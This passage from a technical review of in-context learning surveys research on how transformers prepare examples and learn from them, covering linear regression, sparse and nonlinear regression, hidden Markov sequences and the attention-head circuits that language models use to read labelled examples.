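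Fu and colleagues' result may explain how Guo and colleagues' clearest network used only six layers after preparation, when the theoretical bound required more than a thousand gradient steps. At three Newton iterations per layer, six layers would perform 18 iterations, close to the 21 that Fu and colleagues found for a problem of similar difficulty. Nobody has made this comparison directly on Guo and colleagues' networks.

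Later work looked at the weights instead of matching error curves. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear attention networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. They reduced each layer's weights to three numbers, and the resulting rule closely reproduced every layer's activations.

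At each layer, the rule shrinks the data most in the directions where they are largest and also updates the prediction. If the data are 10 times larger in one direction than in another, the step size from Lutz and colleagues' proof reduces that ratio to 6.7 after one layer, 4.5 after two and 3.0 after three. Each layer starts from data that the previous layers have made more even, and the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the condition number.

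Von Oswald's group had found the same rule in earlier work on regression and called it GD++, interpreting it as preconditioned gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues object that gradient descent searches for a parameter, whereas the network only transforms data and was never trained to represent a parameter. They consider the rule closer to Newton–Schulz iteration, the form of Newton's method that Fu and colleagues used. Fu and colleagues themselves mention a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order speed by implicitly approximating the inverse.

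The dispute is therefore partly about terminology, since both sides can describe the same update in their own terms. But some differences go beyond terminology. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction for dynamical systems, the layers rescale the query and leave the original states fixed, so the gains do not compound as they do in GD++. That slower method also closely matched trained transformers, though on different tasks.

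Softmax networks may use another variant. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, trained a softmax attention network without MLPs on systems of 15 linear equations. The median condition number fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer, although training rewarded only the prediction. The network's errors did not match those of gradient descent or of conjugate gradient, a faster standard method. Each layer replaces the examples with mixtures of them, combining inputs and labels in the same proportions, so the correct weights don't change. The proportions depend on the inputs but not on the labels.

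By the definitions used here, this mixing is a form of preparation, yet it continues through the layers that also produce the prediction. If ordinary transformers work the same way, binding may have a fairly clear end, but preparation as a whole does not. The result may not carry over to ordinary transformers, because Lutz and colleagues randomly rotated the data before every attention layer, in both training and testing, to make the computation easier to identify. Their tokens also combined inputs and labels from the start.

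Even a transformer explicitly taught one algorithm can learn another. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a single-layer transformer trained on the outputs of ordinary gradient descent. After training, the layer instead performs normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient.

### Hidden states in language models

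Large language models also learn to predict sequences with a hidden state, though nobody trained them on dynamical systems. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 of them sequences from hidden Markov models, in which each observation depends on the current state of an unobserved Markov chain. As in the partly observed systems above, one observation is usually not enough. In most of the 75 versions of the task, the predictions approached the best possible ones as the sequence grew longer.

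One candidate method joins the last few observations and fits a linear rule to them. This is the discrete counterpart of binding several states and then running least squares. This method resembled the language models in some versions of the task, but no method did so across all versions and sequence lengths.

Dai and colleagues found a much simpler division of work in a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, trained on one fixed hidden Markov model. Attention prepared the data by gathering the most recent observations, and the output matrix applied a stored rule to them that was nearly the best linear one. The network had no stage that learned the rule from the prompt, and needed none because the rule never changed.

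In the large models, layer-by-layer probes detected different stages of the computation at different layers, and interventions on the activations showed that the isolated signals affected the predictions. But the probes also detected information in earlier layers that the later computation bypassed.

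## Sparse and nonlinear regression: preparation that already uses the labels

In the regression and dynamical-systems experiments above, the preparation stage hardly depended on the values of the labels. But preparation can also use the labels, which makes it harder to distinguish from learning. The main example comes from *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (Chen, Zhao and Zou, 2024; a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied Markov chains).

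Their task is sparse linear regression. Each input has 16 features, but only four affect the label, and those four change with every prompt. In training, each prompt had 12 context examples and four queries. Each context example was one token containing both x_i and y_i, so the networks did not have to match each x_i with its y_i. The networks had three to six layers and one to eight attention heads per layer.

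Twelve examples are too few to determine 16 arbitrary weights, but when 12 of the weights are zero, a method that exploits this can still do well. Ridge regression cannot, because it shrinks all weights without setting any to zero. Lasso, a variant that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets many weights to zero. With few examples, the trained transformers beat both least squares and ridge regression. In most cases, transformers with four or eight heads per layer did better than those with one head per layer and the same number of parameters.

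### Many heads in the first layer, one in each later layer

To find out where the extra heads help, Chen and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the error rose. In most networks, all heads in the first layer mattered about equally, while each later layer had one head that mattered much more than the rest. The researchers divided each increase by the total for its layer, so these scores only compare heads within a layer, and a head with a high score may be in a layer that contributes little.

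They then kept all heads in the first layer but only the most important one in each later layer, and trained the pruned network for another 60,000 steps. At every layer, linear probes had almost the same prediction error as in the original network. The pruned network also did better than one trained with a single head in every layer, which differs from it mainly in the first layer. Extra heads therefore seem to be useful in the first layer and largely unnecessary above it. The original network may still have used all its heads, since the remaining ones could have learned to replace the removed ones during the additional training.

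In a control task where all 16 features mattered, the number of heads made no clear difference. This suggests that the extra heads help the network find the relevant features.

But a first layer that uses all its heads is not specific evidence of feature selection. Chen and colleagues also trained networks on prompts with inputs and labels in separate tokens, and the heads showed a similar pattern. The first layer of such a network cannot yet relate features to labels, so its heads must be doing something else, perhaps binding each input to its label.

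### Weighting each feature by its correlation with the label

Chen and colleagues propose that the networks run an algorithm they call preprocess-then-optimize. The first layer estimates how strongly each feature is correlated with the label,

r_j = (1/n) Σ x_ij·y_i

where x_ij is feature j of example i. It then multiplies feature j by r_j in every token, including the query. The later layers run gradient descent on the reweighted examples. If the features are independent, r_j approaches zero for an irrelevant feature as the number of examples grows, so the reweighting shrinks that feature.

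They prove that one linear attention layer can do this with one head per feature. Head j uses y_i/n as the key, x_ij as the value and the current token's own feature x_kj as the query. Its output is

Σ x_ij·(y_i/n)·x_kj = r_j·x_kj

which is the reweighted feature. A gradient step needs only one head, so the construction would explain why the later layers depend on one head each. The trained networks cannot follow it literally, however, because it needs 16 heads and they had at most eight.

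The reweighting has a stronger effect than it may seem. Starting from zero, one step of plain gradient descent with step size η gives feature j the weight η·r_j. On the reweighted inputs, the same step gives

(η/n) Σ (r_j·x_ij)·y_i = η·r_j²

The first layer has also multiplied the query's feature by r_j, so the prediction is η Σ_j r_j³·x_qj. If two features have correlations r_j of 0.9 and 0.1, reweighting changes the ratio of their weights from 9 to 1 under plain gradient descent to 0.729 to 0.001, or 729 to 1.

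If there are enough examples to determine all the weights, both versions eventually reach the same least-squares predictions, because descent can undo the rescaling of any feature whose r_j is not zero. But if there are too few, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and the reweighting affects which one descent finds.

In an example with three features, only the first matters, and its weight is 1. The context examples are (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1), and both have the label 1. Plain gradient descent from zero ends at the weights 5/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so it predicts 4/3 for the query (1, 1, 1). The features' correlations with the labels are 1, 0 and 0.5, so the reweighting removes the second feature. Fitting both labels then requires a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the third, which gives the correct prediction of 1.

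Correlations are usually less clear than this. With ten examples and no noise, as in some of the head-masking tests, r_j for an irrelevant feature has a standard deviation of about 0.63, while the true weights of the relevant features have a standard deviation of 1. Cubing increases the typical ratio between them from 1.6 to about 4. The reweighting can also suppress a relevant feature whose correlation happens to be small.

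### Comparison with ridge regression and Lasso

Chen and colleagues compare the methods by their excess risk, the expected squared error beyond what the noise causes. They assume independent standard normal features, of which s out of d are relevant, with weights of equal size. For a well-chosen step size and number of steps, the excess risk of their algorithm is then at most about

σ²·(s/n + d·s²/n²)

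with high probability, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

Least squares, ridge regression and plain gradient descent have an excess risk of at least about σ²·d/n when there are more examples than features. They estimate all d weights, whereas the first term of the new bound corresponds to estimating only s. With fewer examples than features, they also miss about 1 − n/d of the signal, even without noise, which is 37.5% for ten examples and 16 features.

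Lasso's error is about s/n. Chen and colleagues conclude that their algorithm matches this, up to logarithmic factors, when there are at least as many examples (n) as features (d), and does worse when there are fewer examples. Their bound suggests a stricter condition, because its second term stays below the first only if n is at least d·s.

The theorem also requires n to be at least on the order of t²·s³·d^(2/3), where t is the number of gradient steps. For d = 16, s = 4 and a single step, this is about 400 examples, ignoring the unknown constant. The trained networks learned from about a dozen examples, so the theorem does not explain their accuracy. Chen and colleagues also reweighted data directly, without a transformer, and found that gradient descent then reached a lower error than on the raw inputs. This shows that the algorithm is useful, but it does not show that trained networks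 run it.

Other constructions solve the same kind of problem without a special first layer. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) shows that a transformer can run a version of LISTA, an iterative Lasso solver with some trained parameters. In *Transformers with Signatures* (2026), each layer in a series approximates one step of another Lasso solver. Attention takes a gradient step, and the MLP then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any weight smaller than that amount to zero. With a threshold of 0.2, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.7 and 0.

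In this second construction, the MLPs select features a little at every layer. Chen and colleagues' theory leaves out the MLPs, although their trained networks had them. The pattern of heads fits their proposal better, but nobody has directly compared the two accounts on the same trained networks.

### Running gradient descent on the first layer's output

The most direct evidence about the first layer comes from a test that Chen and colleagues call preprocessing probing. They gave trained networks prompts with 117 labelled examples and 11 queries, and took the first layer's output at each query. They then ran gradient descent on ten of these outputs, using the true labels, and measured the error on the eleventh. The error fell further for networks with four or eight heads than for networks with one head.

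The query tokens contain no labels, so any information in them about which features matter must have come from the context examples. But the test doesn't show what the first layer wrote there. It may have multiplied each feature by r_j, or it may have added a rough first prediction, which would also make the remaining problem easier for gradient descent. Linear probes for r_j·x_j and for the one-step prediction could help distinguish the two.

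### Where learning begins

Apart from the step size, the correlations r_1 to r_16 are the weights that plain gradient descent would have after one step. If the proposal is right, the first layer has therefore already done part of the learning by combining all the examples into a rough prediction rule, although it uses this rule to rescale the data rather than to make a prediction.

Guo and colleagues' networks store Φ in their weights, whereas this kind of preparation has to estimate r_j again for each prompt. Changing one label should affect only the token that holds the pair if the preparation is fixed, but every token, including those of the other examples, if it uses reweighting.

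The difference also matters for patching. In the three-feature example, suppose a researcher changes the second label from 1 to 3. If they change it in the prompt, the correlations become 2, −1 and 1.5, and gradient descent eventually predicts about 2 for the query (1, 1, 1). If they change it only after the first layer, the features keep their old weighting, and the prediction is 3. The later layers follow the same procedure in both cases, but a researcher who expected the same prediction might wrongly conclude that the network has no separate learning stage.

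### Nonlinear features from MLPs or from attention

Reweighting can only select among existing features. When the label depends nonlinearly on the input, the network also has to create new features, and theorists disagree about which component is best suited to creating them. Most of their results prove that suitable weights exist, and a few prove that a simplified form of training finds them.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, provide a proof of the second kind for MLPs. They study an MLP followed by one linear attention layer, on tasks that share a fixed Φ, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The network predicts

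(1/n) Σ y_i·h(x_i)ᵀ·W·h(x_q)

where h is the function computed by the MLP and W contains the attention weights. They prove that wherever the slope of the training loss is zero, the network is either at a global optimum or at a saddle point, which training almost always avoids. At a global optimum, it predicts perfectly for any new combination of the features in Φ. On a task that is not such a combination, it can do no better than the closest one.

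The proof assumes an infinitely wide MLP, infinitely long prompts and attention that adapts much faster than the MLP. It is still the clearest theoretical case for preparation fixed in the weights. But the MLP in this model receives only the inputs, so the preparation cannot depend on the labels.

A single MLP followed by attention also has to fit all the features into one token. Quadratic functions of four variables have 15 terms, so a block with room for only 12 features must miss some of them. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* proves that a deeper network can avoid this limit. Each block computes some of the features and takes a gradient step on their weights, and the next block replaces those features with others. Preparation and learning then alternate throughout the network.

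Small trained networks behaved as this theory predicts. Deep ones learned the quadratic functions even with too little room for all 15 terms. A ten-layer network did much worse on cubic functions when the researchers restricted its MLPs to the original inputs, which prevented them from building cubic terms from quadratic ones computed earlier. These results concern only the networks' errors, so they do not show that the trained blocks take turns in this way.

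MLPs can also store information about the tasks instead of transforming the inputs. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, study ordinary linear regression in which the weight vectors of different prompts vary around a common average. Their block applies linear attention, then a linear MLP. The best such block takes one gradient step, and the MLP lets it start from a learned point instead of from zero.

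They also trained six-layer networks based on GPT-2, with and without MLPs. When every weight had an average of 0, the losses were 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without. When the average was 10, the losses were 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without. The MLPs helped even though the task needs no nonlinear features, so a benefit from MLPs is not enough to show that they compute a representation function.

In Hsu and colleagues' construction, attention computes the features by using position information to select specific token entries and multiplying them. One layer can produce x² from x, and the next can produce x³ and x⁴ from x and x², so the number of layers grows only logarithmically with the degree. A final linear attention layer then approximates least squares on the features. Like Φ, the features are fixed and do not depend on the labels. For linear splines, the construction needs only two layers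 and no MLPs.

The construction uses more heads for longer prompts, but trained networks with four heads per layer improved similarly as prompts got longer. The trained networks therefore probably use a method that needs fewer heads. The experiments did not include an analysis of the networks' internal computations.

A network with nonlinear attention can instead use the shortcut described earlier, working with products of the raw inputs. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, showed that such attention can perform gradient descent directly on functions. For example, take the earlier data (1, 3) and (−2, 12), which follow y = 3x². If attention squares the product of key and query, the query 3 gives

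3·(1 × 3)² + 12·(−2 × 3)² = 27 + 432 = 459

A step size of 1/17 gives the correct prediction, 27. Here the nonlinear transformation and the learning happen in the same operation. According to *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, the drawback is that each class of functions needs its own form of attention.

### Finding the relevant direction first

In all these accounts, the features are the same for every prompt. More recent work is on tasks where the useful feature changes between prompts. In a single-index model, the label is g(β·x), where the function g stays the same but the direction β is new in each prompt. Features prepared without the labels would have to cover every possible direction. It is more efficient to use the labels to find β and then apply g to β·x.

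Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning*, proved that a transformer can learn this method through training. Their model has one softmax attention layer, which extracts information about β from the prompt, followed by an MLP, which supplies the nonlinear function. The proof simplifies training to one gradient step on the attention weights, followed by ridge regression for the MLP's output weights.

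Softmax matters because the correlations r_j can miss the relevant direction. Suppose g(z) = z³ − 3z, where z = β·x has a standard normal distribution. The average of z·y is zero, so every r_j is zero on average, but the average of z·y³ is 324. In the proof, the labels enter the exponent of the softmax, which transforms them nonlinearly and so makes the direction detectable.

Nishikawa and colleagues also trained a six-layer network based on GPT-2 on this function with a standard training method. The number of context examples it needed grew roughly as d^1.15, where d is the number of input dimensions, so doubling d multiplied the number by about 2.2. For methods with fixed features, the theoretical minimum grows as d³, so doubling d multiplies it by 8. This is good evidence that the trained network adapts its features to the prompt, though it doesn't show which layers do so.

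The ability is not unique to transformers. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified version of Mamba, a sequence model that does not use attention.

Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compared the two orders directly. One model applies fixed nonlinear features before linear attention, and the other applies attention to the raw inputs and then a learned nonlinear function. They proved that, for very large training sets with many different tasks, the first model needs about d^k examples in a prompt to learn the degree-k part of the function, while the second needs only about d examples for all degrees together.

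They also trained both models on 24 directions, with 32-dimensional inputs and 1,024 examples per prompt. The table gives each model's mean squared error on the 24 training directions and on new ones. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Training prompts | Directions | Fixed features first | Attention first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Training | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 36,864 | New | 0.675 | 0.421 |
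| 1,200,000 | Training | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 1,200,000 | New | 0.657 | 0.354 |

The model with attention first did much better on new directions, but the model with fixed features first did slightly better on the training directions once it had enough data. According to the theory, longer prompts always improve the fixed-features model's predictions. The attention-first model can get worse when test prompts differ in length from training prompts, because its nonlinear function is tuned to the accuracy of the direction estimate at the training length.

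In the model that puts attention first, the lower part learns from the labels and the upper part applies a function stored in the weights, which reverses the order that Guo and colleagues found. This works because the nonlinear function g acts on a single number, β·x, which the network can estimate first. In Guo and colleagues' task, the label combines many different nonlinear functions of x, so a network generally cannot reduce the input to one number first.

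## Language models labelling sentences: writing examples into label tokens and reading them back

The inputs in the regression experiments were short vectors, each in its own token. When a language model labels sentences, each context example spans many tokens, such as a film review followed by "positive". Earlier layers have to extract the relevant information from the sentence and combine it with the label before later layers can compare examples. Since 2023, several groups have found that much of this combined information ends up in the label token.

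### Three accounts of the route from examples to answer

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) blocked attention from the label tokens to everything before them while GPT2-XL and GPT-J classified text. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably, but blocking it in the last five hardly mattered. Blocking the same attention for randomly chosen other words also had little effect. In deep layers, the attention from the last token to each label token predicted the answer fairly well, with an AUC-ROC score near 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues therefore call label words anchors, which collect information in shallow layers and supply it in deep ones. They tested the collecting by intervening on the models, but their evidence for the supplying is a correlation.

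Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, divide the process into three steps. The model encodes each sentence in the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:". It then merges this encoding into the label token. Finally, the last token of the prompt retrieves the label tokens whose sentences resemble the query and copies their labels. To test each step, Cho and colleagues removed the attention links it needs from Llama 3 8B, which labelled 68.55% of the test sentences correctly when given four examples:

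| Change | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No links from example sentences to the token before the label | −30.60 |
| No links from the query sentence to the last token | −28.38 |
| No links from the token before the label to the label token | −3.42 |
| No links from the label tokens to the last token | −10.22 |
| No examples in the prompt | −17.90 |

Removing equal numbers of random links lowered the score by less than two points in each case, so all three steps matter. But the merging step, which is the token binding here, matters surprisingly little. The label token may get most of the information it needs directly from the words of its sentence. Removing the links from the label tokens to the last token also does less harm than leaving out the examples, so some information from the examples must reach the answer another way. Cho and colleagues found one such route,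 which runs between the tokens that precede the labels. Each of these tokens already holds the model's own prediction for its example, which later ones can reuse.

A language model's lower layers already encode the class of a sentence. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, a simple classifier on the activations of layer 34 labelled 84.27% of the sentences correctly, compared with 66.19% for the full model. The classifier learned from 256 labelled sentences and the model from four, so the comparison is weak evidence of which learns better. However, the same classifier did no better on the last layer (83.24%), which suggests that the upper half of the network adds little to the encoding.

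Cho and colleagues' ablations show that the links are necessary for full accuracy, but not that they are enough. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested this in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. They kept only the links from each example's input to its output, from the outputs to the last token, and from the query to the last token. They replaced the activations carried by all other links between different parts of the prompt with activations from prompts made of random words.

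The remaining links preserved at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the capitalisation and capitals tasks. Adding links between neighbouring examples, or more widely between their outputs, brought every task to at least 90% when the prompt had ten examples. These extra links act mostly in the lower half of the network, whereas the last token gathers task information from the outputs mainly in the middle and upper layers.

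The links between examples matter most when some examples are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so this verb fits both the past-tense task and the copying task. With seven such verbs among ten examples, Gemma answered 95% of the queries correctly, but only 56% when it had to compute each example's representation without information from the others. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the representations of the three clear examples with ones from prompts with only clear examples. Accuracy dropped sharply, so the model must represent a clear example differently when the prompt also contains ambiguous ones. As in sparse regression, how the model prepares one example can therefore depend on the others.

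### What a label token stores

None of these studies established which information stored at the label token is used by later layers, or which attention heads write and read it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, answer both questions for three base models with three to four billion parameters each: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In their introductory prompt, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" has the label "bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" has the label "foo". After about a dozen such lines comes the query, "I would not go back to that place", and the model continues with "bar". The model has to get the link between "bar" and complaints from the prompt, because training cannot have taught it.

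Gao and Gao measure the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other. They use pairs of prompts, called twins, that match token for token except in one place. This lets them patch an activation from one twin into the other and measure how much of the difference between the twins it carries.

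Suppose a label token stores the class of its sentence in its key, which attracts attention, and the label in its value, which gets copied. Then exchanging "foo" and "bar" everywhere in the prompt should affect the model's answer through the values, while replacing a complaint with a compliment and keeping its label should affect it through the keys. The table shows the results for Qwen. The last two columns come from patching only the keys or only the values at the label tokens, in the eight heads that match classes most sharply.

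| Change to the prompt | Total effect on the margin | Through the keys | Through the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Each change acts through the expected side. Eight heads account for only part of each effect, but patching the values of all heads in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the label exchange. When Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, the margin moved by just 0.08 nats. The label token may retain other information about its sentence, but little besides the class affects the answer.

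They also point out that patching the keys and values of all label tokens at every layer reproduces the label exchange exactly, and would do so even in an untrained transformer, because the twins differ only in their label tokens. Only patches restricted to some layers, or to keys or values alone, are informative.

These restricted patches come close to the test proposed in the opening section for the strongest claim about a split. Changing a stored pair moves the prediction in the direction the account implies. In the regression example, the size of the change was also predictable, and checking the size here would be a stricter test.

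### Writers and readers

In Qwen, which has 36 layers, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class into the label token. They attend from the label token back to the words of its own sentence and add a vector that points in opposite directions for the two classes. The evidence for their role comes from patching their outputs, where the top twenty accounted for 64% to 92% of the effect. Ablation did not provide similar evidence, since removing six of them did no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers.

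Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, found a similar form of storage in LLaMA-7B. Their main task was to label strings of letters 1 if they had more than five characters and 0 otherwise. In one version, the model scored 78% with normal examples. When Zheng and colleagues gave it examples with random labels but patched in the label tokens' activations from a normal prompt, it scored 66%. When they patched the last token's activation instead, it scored 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the information about the rule was spread over the label tokens. Erasing the string's length from those tokens lowered accuracy when done in early layers but had little effect in the middle ones, where the patches worked best, so by then the model was relying on something more abstract than the length.

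About ninety heads in Qwen's upper layers attend from the last token to the label tokens whose class matches the query's, and copy the labels found there. The query's class comes largely from two heads in layers 22 and 23, which carry 40% of the effect of switching the query to the other class. The vector these two heads write has a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the one in the label tokens, so the query and key matrices of the ninety heads have to translate between the two.

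Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. No single reader had an effect larger than 0.09 nats, partly because no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. But the readers are not just copies of each other. On prompts with invented-word labels, removing seventeen of the twenty lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and amplifying the other three fourfold recovered only about half of the loss.

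An earlier study with the same two labels, *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024), seems to find a much more concentrated mechanism. It identified twelve heads in LLaMA-7B and twelve in GPT-J. Six of the twelve promote "foo" and six promote "bar". The study reports that disabling the six heads for the correct label reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Accuracy so far below the 50% expected from guessing suggests a bias towards the wrong label more than a loss of the ability to match sentences. Without its six "foo" heads, LLaMA-7B almost never answered correctly when the answer was "foo", but its accuracy when the answer was "bar" rose from 89.0% to 99.2%.

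To find out how much of the examples' influence passes through the readers, Gao and Gao changed the class of one example's sentence and patched only the outputs of twenty readers at the last token:

| Model | Share of the change, labels like "quil" and "zorp" | Share of the change, labels like "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 57% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 105% | 117% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 54% |

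A share above 100% means that other components counteract the change. In Llama, about half of the effect reaches the answer without passing through these twenty heads.

Writing and reading can overlap. In Qwen, writing continues to layer 23, but reading starts at layer 21. In Llama, the class of a sentence affected the answer through the label tokens in layers 7 to 20, with almost no effect in the seven layers below or the seven above. This is consistent with the class being written in the middle layers and fully read by the last few, although the total effect was only 0.23 nats.

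### Writing the class by hand

These models failed on some rules however many examples the prompt contained, including rules about a word's parity, its third letter and digits. For each of these rules, the class could not be read linearly from the last token at any layer. If the models fail because their lower layers do not compute the class, supplying it should let the upper layers succeed.

In parity prompts, Gao and Gao added a class vector at layer 16 to the label tokens of all examples in the query's class and to the query itself. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. It stayed practically the same when they added the vector only to the label tokens or only to the query, or when they used random vectors. Adding the class vector to the label tokens of the wrong class made the model worse.

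This resembles the pasting experiment, but it has no trained input part that could adapt to the upper layers. However, the test is also easier, because the experimenters worked out which examples belonged with the query and the network only had to match the marks and copy a label. Even then, accuracy stayed well below the 96% that Qwen reaches on ordinary prompts with six examples per class.

The vector also works better when it is added over several layers. In SmolLM3, adding it at a single layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while spreading the same total over four layers raised it by 0.56. At twice the total, the gains were 0.20 and 0.69. Gao and Gao think each layer reworks what the previous ones wrote, so preparing a label token takes more than one copying step.

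If the missing class causes these failures, examples can teach a model only distinctions that its lower layers already represent, much as the regression networks relied on a Φ stored in their weights. Those distinctions may include some superficial properties. LLaMA-7B learned Zheng and colleagues' rule about string length, with over 80% accuracy in the main version of the task when given more than seven examples.

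### A signal that turns the reading on

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that always copied an earlier label after an arrow would usually be wrong. How well Qwen reads examples back from label tokens depends heavily on whether any label has appeared twice. It gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, and 60% to 80% of the time with two.

Because softmax weights always sum to one, readers that find nothing to copy must still put their attention somewhere. Most of it goes to the first token of the prompt, known as the attention sink. Suppose that n of the N label tokens match the query and that a match raises a token's attention score by L. The share of a reader's attention that goes to matching label tokens is then

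m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + S)

where S stands for the sink and all remaining tokens. For example, take six matches among twelve label tokens and L = 2. If S is 20, the reader spends 63% of its attention on the matches. If S is 200, it spends 18%. Raising or lowering the sink's score therefore turns the reading down or up without changing how well the reader distinguishes the classes.

The signal that controls the sink starts in layers 1 to 9, where sixteen heads detect whether the same label token has occurred before. Heads in layers 20 to 23 gather the results at the last token, where the signal lowers the sink's score relative to those of the matching label tokens. When a prompt had four different labels, one of the sharpest reading heads put 91% of its attention on the first token. After Gao and Gao removed the sixteen early heads and added the signal by hand, that share fell to 37%.

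This gate complicates the two-stage picture because the early layers, besides preparing pairs, also compute a fact about the whole prompt that regulates how the upper layers use those pairs. Changing one label token can therefore change how the upper layers read all the others, if it creates or removes a repetition. The stored classes and labels alone are not enough to predict the answer.

The gate is less fully explained than the readers. Removing the sixteen heads moved the signal only about halfway to its level in prompts without repetition, and the source of the other half is unknown. Only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passes through the queries of the twenty main readers. The gate is much weaker in Llama, which still produced a label for 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen. In SmolLM3, removing the early heads shifted the signal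 as expected, but the margin rose by 0.90 nats instead of falling.

Gao and Gao also trained small four-layer transformers to find out why a gate develops. No gate appeared in six networks trained on data where copying a matching label was always correct, although label tokens and readers worked much as in the large models. They then changed the training data so that copying never helped when all labels were different. Four of five networks learned this version of the task, and all four developed a gate. Reading examples therefore does not require a gate, but training can favour one when reading is sometimes a mistake.

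### Opposing heads, late layers and the meanings of words

Gao and Gao call another group of heads brakes, because they lower the probability of the most recent label. Removing 24 of these heads in layers 22 to 34 of Qwen raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The readers favour later examples, by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label token to the last, and the brakes largely cancel this bias. Yu and Ananiadou traced the same bias to position information in the attention scores. When they removed the influence of that information from their twelve heads, the bias shrank by 17%.

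In Qwen, later layers write most of the answer, using what the readers retrieve. On prompts with a margin of 0.68 nats, attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 directly, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed only 0.14, and the last MLPs subtracted 0.11. Gao and Gao patched the readers' outputs while freezing the inputs to later components, and found that a quarter to a third of the readers' effect passes through late attention heads, about 40% passes through late MLPs, and the rest goes straight to the output. SmolLM3 shows a similar pattern, but in Llama freezing the late inputs removed none of the effect. A description of Qwen or SmolLM3 therefore needs a third step, in which late layers turn the retrieved labels into an answer.

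A late step also appears in other tasks. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models several examples of an unknown arithmetic operation, including one example that followed the wrong operation. Linear probes found both operations mainly in the early and middle layers. The logit lens, which converts each layer's activations directly into output probabilities, showed confidence in either operation only in late layers. This supports the weakest claim about a split, that the two steps happen in the expected order. The paper also gives some causal evidence, since disabling a few heads linked to the errors improved performance by more than 10%.

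When the labels have their own meanings, much of the answer comes from outside the circuit. Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals and food "animal" and "food", then swapped the labels. In Qwen, the average margin over four such word pairs was 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum of these margins, about 2.9 nats, is the part that follows the examples, while half the difference, about 2.5, follows the words' meanings. Removing the MLPs outside the circuit reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary ones, so these MLPs seem to supply much of the meaning.

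The circuit also changes with the labels. For arbitrary labels, Gao and Gao kept 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads active at the last token and replaced the other heads' outputs with outputs from similar prompts. This preserved about half of the margin for labels like "foo" and "bar", and about 60% for invented words. For natural labels, they had to add 110 more heads, many of them readers that hardly matter when the label is arbitrary. With all 189 heads, the margin for arbitrary labels was higher than in the intact model, because many of the excluded heads oppose the answer. These tests left the label tokens intact, so they show that the selected heads can read from those tokens, but not whether they can write the examples into them.

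*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) further divides the reading process between two kinds of attention heads. Some bring the last token's activation into the range that represents the possible labels, and others move it towards the correct label. Ablating the first kind left the model unable to identify the possible labels, whereas ablating the second mainly reduced accuracy.

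Several of Gao and Gao's predictions failed. The attention formula, fitted to prompts with twelve examples, closely fit 127 of 140 heads. They predicted a median error below 0.07 for prompts with eighteen examples, but it was 0.15. Each head seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching label tokens, so each token gets less when there are more examples. One reader head gave six matching tokens 18% of its attention in total and nine matching tokens 19%.

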